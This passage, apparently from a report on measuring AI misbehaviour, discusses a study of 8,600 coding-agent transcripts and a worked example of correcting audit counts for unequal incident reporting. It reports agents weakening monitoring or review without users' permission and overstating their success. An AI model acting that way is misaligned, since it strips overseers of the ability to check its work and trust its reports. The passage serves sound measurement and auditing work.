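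A follow-up in a wider sample can then show how common a pattern is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does this for some of the behaviour that METR collected. It examines 8,600 real transcripts from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its authors' own use of coding agents. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success. At such low rates, small errors in judging the transcripts matter. If 1% of innocent sessions were wrongly flagged, about half of the severe monitoring cases would be false. People who use coding agents for public projects may also differ from those who use them inside companies.

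A wider sample can also correct for unequal reporting. Among the 1,000 invented deployments, the known failures were 12.8 with the measure and 2.4 without it. Dividing these by their reporting rates, 80% with the measure and 20% without it, gives the true totals of 16 and 12. Auditors could estimate those rates by inspecting a random sample of deployments and counting how many of the failures they find had already been reported. But serious failures are rare, and inspecting 100 deployments of each kind would find only about two with the measure and six without it. Auditors would therefore have to inspect many more, or measure how often operators report milder, more common incidents and assume that they report serious ones at the same rate.
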